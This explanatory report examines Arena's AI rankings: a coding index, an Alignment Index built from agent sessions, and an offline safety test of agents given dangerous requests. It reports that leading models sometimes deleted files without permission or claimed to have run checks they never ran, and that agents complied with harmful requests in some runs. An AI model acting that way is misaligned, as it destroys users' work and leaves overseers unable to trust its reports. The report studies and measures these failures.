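The choice of signals can decide which model ranks first. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions, using four signals. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points but scored 1,338 on task completion, second to Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,346, so the other signals must have put it ahead of Sonnet. On these figures, someone who cares only about task completion has little reason to prefer Fable, particularly as a typical task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet.

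Tests of whether something works overlap with votes on whether people like it. In November, Arena reported on AI agents that judge an application by using it. Training a model only on the agents' verdicts raised its score by 50 Arena points, enough to win 57% of votes against a previously equal rival.

Some failures matter even if the user is satisfied. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, uses 90,000 real agent sessions to compare how well 27 models act as people intend. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

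Such an index can count only detected failures. A log can show that an agent never ran a test it claimed to have run, but running the wrong test is much harder to detect. Sampling noise is also a problem again when failures are rare. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A model that destroyed someone's work once in every 1,000 sessions on average would do so about three times in that sample, and would have a 4% chance of not doing so at all.

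Arena's newest ranking leaves out live users. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a preview that Arena published on 3 December. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 downloadable models in an offline environment. Other AI models judged whether the agent had helped. On average, agents complied in about 15% of runs, with rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

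Those figures depend heavily on the definition of failure. Counting a model as failing if it complies at least once in five attempts raises the average to 28.8% and MiniMax's figure to 68.3%. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before eventually refusing, which a judge who read only its final answer would miss. The test also provides little evidence about how models would respond to a patient criminal who rephrases a request after each refusal, because no live person followed up.

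Even an accurate record usually stops when the session ends. A programmer may approve code and discover a month later that it has been losing customers' orders. Waiting for such results would give a better measure of quality but delay the ranking. Arena's November coding index already lists models from GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, so many users of one version might have moved on to the next before its long-term results came in.
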